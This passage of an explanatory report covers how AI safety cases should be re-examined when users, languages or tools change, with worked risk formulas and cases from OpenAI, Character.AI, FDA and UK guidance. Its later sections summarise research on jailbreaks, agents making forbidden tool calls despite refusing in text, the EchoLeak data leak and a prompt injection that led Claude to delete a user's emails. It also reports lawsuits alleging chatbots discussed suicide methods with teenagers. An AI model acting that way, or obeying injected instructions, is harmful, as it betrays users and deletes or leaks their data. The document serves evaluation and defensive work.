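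Other arguments concern what a system can access. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a system with no external network access cannot leak sensitive data. This is about as strong as AI safety arguments get, but giving the system a browser makes the premise false.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a safeguard argument in detail. Their hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It pays a red team, a group of people who try to get round the safeguards, and records how long they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then estimates the risk with a formula:

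$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts to cause harm in a year, $D$ is the expected damage from each success, $f(t)$ describes how much time people put into an attempt, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds. The developer finds how much risk the assistant adds by subtracting the risk that would exist without it.

The safeguards reduce risk by delaying attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that someone needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the person has the same chance of success on day 80 that they would otherwise have had on day 20, and many people will have given up by then.

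New users can break this argument even if the model stays the same. More of them may try to cause harm, which raises $a$, or they may be more patient, which changes $f(t)$. They may also get around the safeguards faster than the red team did, which would make the 60 days an overestimate. Clymer and colleagues assume that the red team is more competent on average than novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

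New tools affect other quantities in the argument. They can raise the chance of success, the damage, or the speed at which someone uses the answers, and they may leave the developer less time to react. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crosses the threshold three months after someone finds a trick that defeats all the safeguards, so the developer's one-month deadline for fixing problems is short enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if a user could cause large-scale harm within days.

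Some of the evidence for safeguards can remain valid through many changes. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, by measuring how long it takes a banned user to regain access. The developer needs to run this test only once for each set of identity checks. The invented company can therefore reuse its ban test results when it adds a browser, but not when teenagers sign up through a different identity check.

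### Safety cases that update after launch

Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues for "dynamic" safety cases, which link claims about a system to safety performance indicators measured while people use it. When an indicator moves out of its accepted range, the developer knows which part of the argument to revisit.

Safety engineers have developed similar methods outside frontier AI. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), each indicator has a threshold and is tied to one claim in the safety argument. If the indicator crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The claim can also be false when the threshold hasn't been crossed, so normal readings don't prove that the argument holds. Lagging indicators count past events, such as incidents, while leading indicators, such as unexpected fail-safe activations, give warning before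 a severe loss. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) links indicators to assumptions and evidence as well as to claims.

Indicators that track assumptions matter most when the users change. In Lee and colleagues' own pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update, the developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that benchmark scores didn't fall significantly, that indicators stayed within limits it had set in advance, and that somebody revalidated and approved the safety case. If the invented company admitted teenagers, the benchmark comparison would pass automatically because the model would be the same.

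A more informative indicator would be the share of conversations in which the user appears to be under 18, because it would test the assumption that users are adults. If the share rose, the reviewers could reopen the gate before any incident occurred, even if the company had never decided to admit teenagers and they had lied about their age. For a planned launch, though, the reviewers still have to sort the evidence first, because there is nothing to measure until the new users arrive.

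### Changes approved in advance

A developer that can foresee a change can agree on the tests before making it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for AI medical devices through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

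The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA's more detailed December 2024 edition recommends that the methods keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations". The methods cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. These recommendations aren't binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that meets the legal requirements.

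In a draft for medical devices in general, the FDA has also proposed a table that matches each planned change to the tests that apply to it, according to JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs*. This table is much like the sorting table above, except that a regulator reviews it before the manufacturer changes anything.

Under the same draft, a plan can cover only changes that keep a device within its intended use, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. In Al-Faruque (2024), *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs*, FDA official Jessica Paulsen says that plans generally aren't suitable for changing a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for), though there may be exceptions. She also advises manufacturers to propose a "handful" of specific changes rather than a long list of possible ones.

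Under the FDA's approach, the invented company could get advance approval to retrain its classifier on new examples, with the tests and pass marks already fixed. Opening the product to teenagers would probably require a new review. This distinction seems right, because a company can specify a test in advance only if it already knows what to measure.

The UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) has a broader scheme for public services that use AI. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) lists five kinds of update and sets a response to each in advance. The response depends on the service's risk tier, from R1 (low) to R4 (critical):

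| Update | Response at R1 | Response at R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a prompt or configuration | A colleague reviews it and the team logs it | A change board reviews it, and the team runs a small trial release and rehearses going back |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Compare with the baseline | Independent revalidation, with provision for an external audit |
| New version of the service's own model | Record the version and the changes | Recertify every quarter |
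| Supplier changes its model | Notify the owner | Halt the service until the senior owner signs off on a revalidation |
| Change to the documents the system draws on | Spot-check quality | Expert and independent evaluation, with an audit of citations |

CDDO forbids silent updates at every tier, so each model change must leave a record. It also wants services to pause by default when a supplier changes a model, although this is hard to reconcile with only notifying the owner at R1.

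The five updates don't include a change of users, and they would include a new tool only if someone treated it as a configuration change. But the risk tier depends partly on the users, since CDDO puts services for vulnerable groups in R4. A service that gives staff non-binding guidance might start in R2 and belong in R4 once teenagers can use it, without any of the five updates. CDDO does allow reassessment after a "material change", which could include new users.

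### Cost, and changes that interact

One objection to retesting is that it is too slow. CDDO raises the related concern that the most common failure it sees in government departments is not deploying AI at all, because no one knows what is good enough. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

Sorting the earlier results makes the work more manageable, though still substantial. Suppose that confirming an old result takes half a day, rerunning a test takes three days and building a new one takes 15 (invented figures). Rebuilding all seven tests for the browser and email account would take 105 working days. Following the table, the company would reuse one result, rerun three tests and build three new ones, which would take 54.5 days. Rerunning all seven would take only 21 days, but three of the tests would measure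 the wrong thing.

Reuse is the cheapest choice, so the company should require a written reason for every reused result, including the assumptions that someone checked.

Sorting can also fail when two changes interact. The table has one column for teenagers and one for the new tools, but none for teenagers who have the tools. The company would write a new self-harm test for teenagers and rerun the adult test with the browser and email turned on. Neither test would cover a distressed fifteen-year-old who asks the assistant to email a stranger they met online.

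Sometimes each change looks harmless by itself. Suppose a company lets its assistant read a user's inbox, and reviewers approve this because the assistant can't send anything out. Months later, the company adds a browser, and different reviewers approve it because the browser test involves no private data. The assistant can now read private messages and enter them into a website.

The factors behind expected failures multiply, so small increases in several of them can combine into a large one. If the company reopens the gate only when one factor doubles, the number of users and the uses per user could each grow by 80% without a review. Expected failures would then be 3.24 times as high.

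Goemans and colleagues caution that, in a safety case as a whole, several risks can each be acceptable and still add up to an unacceptable total, and that separate test scores can miss abilities that come from combining skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "risk creep" to describe the gradual escalation that can happen when developers judge risk against a moving baseline. The same escalation can happen when reviewers compare each change only with the last approved version.

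They can avoid it by comparing the planned system with the version each test last ran on, and treating all the differences as one change. In the inbox example, the second group of reviewers would then have seen the inbox access and the browser together. Testing every combination would soon become impractical, since ten changes make 45 pairs. The company should start with pairs in which one change supplies what the other needs to cause harm, such as private data and a way to send it out, or vulnerable users and actions that nobody can undo.

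## What changes when a new group of users is admitted

Even if the invented company doesn't change the software, opening its assistant to teenagers may change every factor in the formula for expected failures: the number of users ($N$), uses per user ($u$), prevalence ($q$) and the failure rate ($f$). It may also change the severity weight ($s$).

Character.AI and OpenAI both let teenagers in first and built most of their separate protections later, as lawsuits over users' deaths accumulated.

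### How two companies came to separate minors from adults

Character.AI runs an app where people chat with characters that mimic celebrities, historical figures or fictional people. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), her lawsuit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots and that the company failed to notify her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

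On the day the family sued, Character.AI introduced changes to stop its chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first, and less as the date approached. The company said it would still let them make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

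Blocking sexual conversations tightened a safeguard, but somebody still had to measure how often it failed. Ending open-ended chat for users under 18 removed the risky use itself, so their protection now depends mainly on whether the company can identify them.

The protections for a new group of users may also depend on who owns the company. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits in 2026, and in October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and sought a buyer. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) that 40 attorneys general had asked for protections for children in any sale. A sale is a good reason to review a deployment gate again, since a new owner might not keep the old limits.

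OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company historically specified "a single ideal model behavior for all of our users" and added protections for known minors as ChatGPT grew. OpenAI published it in August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. One lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life that April. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The article counted at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths by March 2026. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement while the courts establish the facts.

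OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. In August 2026 it launched a separate version for teenagers, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT automatically puts users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates they are under 18. The teen version has stricter safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. It also should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings. Parents who have linked their account to their child's are notified in a few high-risk situations. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) adds that the launch covered free and paid personal plans worldwide, with full availability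 in Australia expected in September.

OpenAI also added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the documents on safety testing that it publishes with its models. The evaluations test a model against standards written for teenagers, using hard cases on topics such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods.

### How often dangerous situations arise

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October 2025, is a rare public estimate of prevalence. It covers the whole user population in three areas, and also reports how GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, scored on hard test conversations before and after an update:

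| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Test answers that met OpenAI's standard, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

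OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week. If the October shares still held, about 1.35 million people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 were showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither that update nor the launch of ChatGPT for Teens included new shares. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed.

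The updated model still failed 9% of the suicide and self-harm tests, but that rate shouldn't be multiplied by 1.35 million. OpenAI picked the test conversations because earlier models handled them badly, and its addendum to the GPT-5 system card cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. For real conversations, OpenAI estimates that the update cut substandard replies by about 65% in the first two areas and 80% in the third, but it doesn't give the starting rates, so outsiders know roughly how $f$ changed but not its value.

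Experts don't always agree on what counts as a failure either. Clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They still found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from it than from GPT-4o, an older model.

A 65% cut multiplies the failure rate by 0.35. A new group would cancel out this improvement if the risky situation came up about 2.9 times as often among its members as among existing users. OpenAI doesn't break its shares down by age, so they don't show whether teenagers are such a group, and the invented company can't assume that its prevalence for teenagers is 0.15%.

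### What a classifier's flag means in a new group

A change in prevalence also affects what share of a classifier's warnings are correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose the invented company uses a classifier to find conversations in which a user may be at risk. It catches 90% of the risky conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The risky share is 0.05% among adults and 0.2% among teenagers. (All of these figures are invented.) In a million conversations from each group, the company would see:

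| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | 500 | 2,000 |
| Risky conversations flagged | 450 | 1,800 |
| Risky conversations missed | 50 | 200 |
| Other conversations flagged by mistake | 9,995 | 9,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.3% | 15.3% |

The share of correct flags comes from this formula, where $q$ is the prevalence:

$$\text{share of correct flags} = \frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)}$$

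The classifier is exactly as good as before, although the last row alone might suggest that it works better for teenagers. It misses four times as many conversations because there are four times as many for it to detect.

A fairly small group can add a lot of risk in this way. If the company has a million adult conversations a week and gains 250,000 from teenagers, traffic grows by a quarter, but both risky conversations and missed ones double, with the risky ones rising from 500 to 1,000.

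Many classifiers produce a score instead of a simple yes or no. A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency, so that out of all the adult conversations with a score of 10%, one in ten is really risky. When prevalence changes from $q$ to $q'$, the company can convert the old probability $p$ into a new one, $p'$, by working with odds. (The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.)

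$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{q'/(1-q')}{q/(1-q)}$$

Going from 0.05% to 0.2% multiplies the odds by about 4. A score of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and four times that is about 0.445, or a probability of 31%. A conversation that scores 10% is therefore about three times as likely to be risky if a teenager wrote it.

Suppose the company sends an adult's conversation to a reviewer once the score reaches 10%. To step in at the same real risk for teenagers, it has to use a cut-off of about 2.7%. If it kept the 10% cut-off, teenagers would have to be in greater danger than adults before anyone reviewed their conversations.

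The correction assumes that only prevalence has changed. The classifier must score risky teenage conversations like risky adult ones, and harmless teenage conversations like harmless adult ones. That may well be false. A teenager might joke about dying after a bad exam, and might describe real despair in slang that was rare in the classifier's training data. If so, the classifier performs differently on teenagers, and the odds formula gives a wrong answer that looks precise.

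Suppose the classifier catches only 60% of risky conversations among teenagers and wrongly flags 3% of the others (these figures are also invented). In a million conversations, it would then miss 800 risky ones instead of 200, and only 3.9% of its flags would be right, a smaller share than for adults.

The company couldn't discover this by counting flags. It would see about 31,000 flags per million conversations, and if it assumed that the classifier worked as well as before, it would calculate a prevalence of about 2.4%, twelve times the true figure. It needs a sample of teenage conversations, including ones the classifier didn't flag, labelled by people who understand how teenagers write. It can then use that sample to remeasure how much the classifier catches and how much it flags by mistake.

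### How badly failures hurt, and what users are trying to do

The case for a higher severity weight is based on how teenagers develop. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites known differences in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation. These could make a bad reply more harmful, because a teenager may be quicker to act on it. They could also make some risky situations more common, such as questions about dangerous viral challenges. A developer can't tell from these differences whether $s$ should be twice as high for teenagers or ten times. OpenAI avoids choosing a number by setting stricter rules for teenagers.

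Stricter rules also change what counts as a failure. A romantic role play that is fine for an adult is a violation in ChatGPT for Teens, so a model giving the same replies has a higher failure rate under the stricter rules.

The mix of intentions changes too. An adult who asks a chatbot to solve an algebra problem probably wants the answer, but a fifteen-year-old who sends the same message may be trying to get out of doing homework. When a teenager seems to be doing this, OpenAI now shows a reminder that directs them to Study Mode, which uses guiding questions to work through the problem. Tests of dangerous requests would not have revealed the need for this feature. The same reasoning can also justify looser safeguards, as when a developer relaxes them for vetted professionals because their requests are more likely to be legitimate.

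Teenagers, unlike adults, may also have a reason to evade the age check. In early 2026 OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. The company's council of wellbeing experts warned that underage users would almost certainly find ways to access it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting.

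There is less evidence on whether teenagers are worse at spotting a chatbot's errors. The chief executive of CodeAI, an education organisation that has a partnership with OpenAI, wants every student to be able to catch AI's mistakes, but OpenAI's announcement includes no data on how often they do. The effect could be large. If adults noticed 80% of the assistant's wrong answers and teenagers noticed 50% (invented figures), teenagers would miss two and a half times as many errors as adults, with no change in the model's accuracy. A company could measure the difference directly by showing both groups answers with planted mistakes.

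### Longer conversations and more people

A new group's conversations can also differ in length. Even if a safeguard is equally reliable throughout a conversation, more replies mean more chances to fail. Suppose each reply independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure (an invented figure). A conversation with 10 replies then has about a 1% chance of containing at least one failure, and one with 500 replies has about a 39% chance.

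Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, which it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In February 2026, it announced evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. This is progress, but a person in distress may also start a new chat every evening. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to keep its safeguards reliable across several conversations.

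The invented company's self-harm test should therefore match teenagers' conversations in length as well as vocabulary. If its test conversations stop after ten messages, the company can't see what happens to someone who treats the assistant as a companion and talks to it for hours.

Time limits affect a different part of the formula. Character.AI's two-hour cap and the Quiet Hours during which parents can switch ChatGPT off reduce how much a teenager uses the system, and perhaps how long each conversation gets, without making any single reply safer.

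More users can also overwhelm safeguards that depend on people. At the invented company, a million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 mistaken flags, which a large team might be able to read. A hundred million would produce about a million, and nobody would read most of them. The classifier would be as accurate as before, but $f$ would rise because the safeguard includes the reviewers as well as the classifier. Real companies could face this limit too, since OpenAI has described a "small team" that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others.

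### Safeguards in other languages

When a product opens in a new country, people often use it in a language the original tests didn't cover. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test of this effect by government AI institutes. Singapore's institute led the exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

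The institutes started with English and Japanese test prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated these into up to ten languages, and native speakers checked the translations. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. The institutes reported the models' scores anonymously.

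On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, but every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English result. Results for jailbreaks were much worse than these averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

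English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, one model's English answers were about 8% less acceptable than those in its best other language, and the other model's were about 14% less acceptable. The models also differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. So a developer can't apply a standard adjustment for each language and has to test its own model in the languages its new users speak.

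The institutes also compared a language model acting as a judge with the human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In some languages, the judge's error was as large as the safety gap the test was meant to measure. The most common reason was that the judge often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful content. An automated gate with this flaw would make the model look safer than it is.

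Translating a test isn't enough to adapt it to a new population. The Canadian institute's Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but it evaluated the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some prompts no longer described anything malicious. The right answer can also depend on the country. A reply that recommends the US crisis line, 988, may be of little use to a teenager in Nairobi, even if its English is perfect. In August 2025 OpenAI was directing people in crisis to 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK and an international directory elsewhere.

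Vij and colleagues present their results as indicative. They used one run per language and few annotators, and some translations were imperfect. The models are also old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and lists only one later joint test by the same network, on agents in July 2025.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a smaller test, from September 2026, with a similar result. It ran 75 harmful requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in English and five other languages. None of the English answers was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%) were, which testing only in English would have missed. Software did both the translating and the judging, so the exact rate is doubtful given what the institutes found about automated judges.

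The institutes didn't include self-harm among their five categories or separate users by age. If the invented company opened its assistant to teenagers in Korea, these results would give it reason to worry about jailbreaks, but it would still need to write its own self-harm test in Korean.

### Estimating age, and the cost of getting it wrong

Separate safeguards for minors only help if the company knows which users are minors. A birth date entered at sign-up is easy to fake, and many people don't want to upload an identity document, so companies estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including the general topics someone talks about, when and how they use the account, and how long it has existed. eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that Character.AI at first judged age by the type of character a person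 chose to talk to. KSL's *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* reports that Meta looks at clues such as birthday posts, friends and login times, and that such methods can estimate an age but can't verify a birth date.

When OpenAI's system can't confidently estimate a user's age, it applies the teenage safeguards. An account can move into ChatGPT for Teens even after years of adult use if a later prediction suggests that its owner is under 18. Adults can leave the teen version by taking a live selfie or uploading an identity document through Persona, an outside company, which deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives the date of birth or an age estimate, but not the document.

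Adults whom the system mistakes for minors lose features and privacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes frustrated adults in teen mode who saw the demand for proof of age as an invasion of their privacy. Someone who has told a chatbot about their health or their marriage may be especially reluctant to show it their face. ChatGPT remains usable in teen mode, but an adult mistaken for a minor at Character.AI loses open-ended chat, the main reason to use the app.

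A minor mistaken for an adult gets safeguards that the company tested for adults. At one point, OpenAI's system classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Engadget. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

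The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% and says one user in ten could end up in the wrong group, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. An error rate over all users combines adults misclassified as minors with minors misclassified as adults. Because adults far outnumber minors, it mostly reflects how often the system misclassifies adults. A gate condition for an age check should therefore limit each error rate separately. With more than 900 million weekly users, about 100 million of them under 18, each percentage point of misclassified adults is roughly 8 million people, while each percentage point of misclassified minors is about 1 million.

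A developer can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, and the right balance depends on how different the two versions are. As long as the adult version of ChatGPT refuses explicit content, a 12% error exposes minors to somewhat weaker protection. Adult mode would have made the same error much more harmful. OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web lists the age errors among the reasons, along with objections from staff, advisers and investors and difficulty keeping illegal scenarios out of the model's output.

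A legal settlement has since set numeric limits on age-check errors. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay US states up to about $18 billion over claims that Facebook and Instagram harmed young users, though it denied them and a judge still had to approve the deal. Biometric Update's *Meta agrees to enhanced age assurance in $18B settlement* reports that commercially available age checks on the two platforms may wrongly pass as adults no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. An independent tester must certify the checks, and an independent auditor must review them every year.

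The two limits make sense, because it is hard to tell a seventeen-year-old from an adult, and mistaking a thirteen-year-old for one is probably worse. OpenAI's reported 12% would exceed both limits, although the settlement doesn't cover ChatGPT and the figure may be out of date.

Even a good age check leaves some teenagers in the adult version. If the invented company's check misses 12% of them, about 30,000 of the 250,000 teenage conversations each week will take place under adult safeguards, and about 60 of those will be risky. The company should therefore run the new self-harm test on the adult version too. It should probably have done so before deciding to admit teenagers, since some were almost certainly using the assistant already.

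## What changes when the system can act on its own

The invented company also plans to give its assistant a browser and an email account. When the assistant gives bad advice now, a person still decides whether to follow it. With the new tools, the assistant could submit the wrong form or email the wrong person before anyone notices.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, points out that an agent's plans, tool calls and memory updates can all affect the outside world, and that a minor early error can lead to a serious action later. Testing only the agent's replies would miss this. The survey recommends that release gates measure the process, such as how often an agent breaks a constraint, as well as the outcome.

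Each new power makes a different condition in a chatbot's deployment gate less informative. No standard prescribes the replacements in the right-hand column, but researchers and developers already use several of them.

| New power | Chat-era measure that stops being informative | Measure that can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Share of harmful requests that the model refuses in text | Share of harmful requests that lead to a forbidden action, whatever the reply says |
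| Accounts and network access | Severity of the worst reply | The most damage one run can do with its permissions, and how much of it people can undo |
| Reading web pages and emails | Share of users' jailbreak attempts that succeed | Share of attacks hidden in content that succeed, for each kind of tool and number of attempts |
| Memory | Failure rate in conversations that start afresh | Number of later tasks that one stored error affects, and the time it takes to remove |
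| Long runs | Failure rate per reply | Share of complete runs, of realistic length, that include an unauthorised action |
| Several agents | Score of each agent alone | Failure rate of the whole group on a shared task |

### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Refusal tests were designed for chatbots, and a good score is a poor guide to what the same model does with tools. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, gave eight models 100 harmful tasks, first as chatbots and then as browser agents, keeping the two versions of each task as similar as possible. For example, the chatbot was asked to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the agent was asked to write one to a particular address. GPT-4o attempted 12 of the tasks as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent, with no tricks used to get past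 its safeguards. When people reworded the tasks, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98, and an agent based on o1-preview attempted 63.

Researchers have found a similar gap in newer models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools for work in six regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. All six models sometimes refused in their final message but had also attempted a forbidden tool call. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that every action was authorised, this happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 jailbreak runs.

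That count can mislead on its own, because a model that never refuses can't contradict itself and would score a perfect zero even if it carried out every harmful request. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore use the share of runs without a forbidden call as their main measure of safety. Changing the system prompt moved this share by 21 percentage points in the most robust model and 57 in the most sensitive, so a result from one system prompt may not hold for another.

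Their test is strict. In four of the six fields, they counted any call to a tool that reads data as forbidden, and they scored what the model attempted, even though a real system might have blocked it. But *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes the same contradiction in an agent that submitted spam and then ended by refusing to help submit it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured more directly how often a refusal fails to carry over. They gave five open-weight models matched versions of each request, with and without tools, and counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

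$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

A model can't improve this figure just by refusing more often in text. The last two columns show the effect of the system prompt:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence, all prompts | Divergence, neutral prompt | Divergence, prompt with safety reminders |
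|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama would look about equally safe in a refusal test, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to its tool use more than twice as often. Command R has the lowest divergence partly because it seldom uses tools. It called one on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A gate based only on unsafe calls could therefore favor an agent because it does little useful work.

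These were fairly small models with no planning or memory, so their rates don't transfer to the largest commercial systems. The software around a model can also produce the gap. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), the same model's refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 58% to 3% in the agent version, which added a role description, instructions for using tools, and descriptions of the tools.

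Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. A pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. This makes the pattern more promising for monitoring models than for fixing them.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks until the researchers added a separate safety-reasoning step and made refusal an explicit action the agent could choose. Both then refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed most harmless ones. Developers should therefore test the finished product, because the same model can behave very differently in a different product.

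The invented company can keep the requests in its refusal test, but it has to log every tool call and fail any run that includes a forbidden one. It should also count attempts separately from completed actions. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but didn't make the models attempt fewer forbidden calls. If the company counted only completed actions, it might not notice that it was relying entirely on the block.

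### How far one mistake can reach

An agent with access to a person's accounts can do some of what that person can do. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the company's browser extension uses the logins a person already has, so it can work in internal dashboards and supplier portals that have no other connection to Claude. This access is much of the extension's appeal, but it also means that a mistake can affect anything those logins open.

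Qi and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A chatbot with no access to email or company files could have read the same text without exposing that data.

Wider reach mostly raises the severity weight, $s$, in the formula for expected failures. For illustration, suppose the invented assistant can email all 500 people in a user's address book. One mistaken message might reach all of them, and a limit of five recipients per errand would cut that to five. The assistant would make the mistake just as often with the limit, so its failure rate wouldn't show the benefit. So the gate condition has to record the assistant's permissions: which accounts it can use, how many people it can contact, how much it can spend, and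 which actions nobody can reverse.

OpenAI has also applied a capability threshold to an agent together with its tools. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, as "High" capability in biology, so the safeguards for that level had to cover the agent's actions as well as its text.

### Hostile instructions in web pages and emails

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user's wishes. The user may be honest and never see the attack.

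Anthropic's browser extension provides an unusually long public record of how a developer has measured this risk while widening access. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced the first trial in August 2025, with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic had tested the extension on 123 cases representing 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, Claude deleted a user's emails because a malicious message claimed that security required it.

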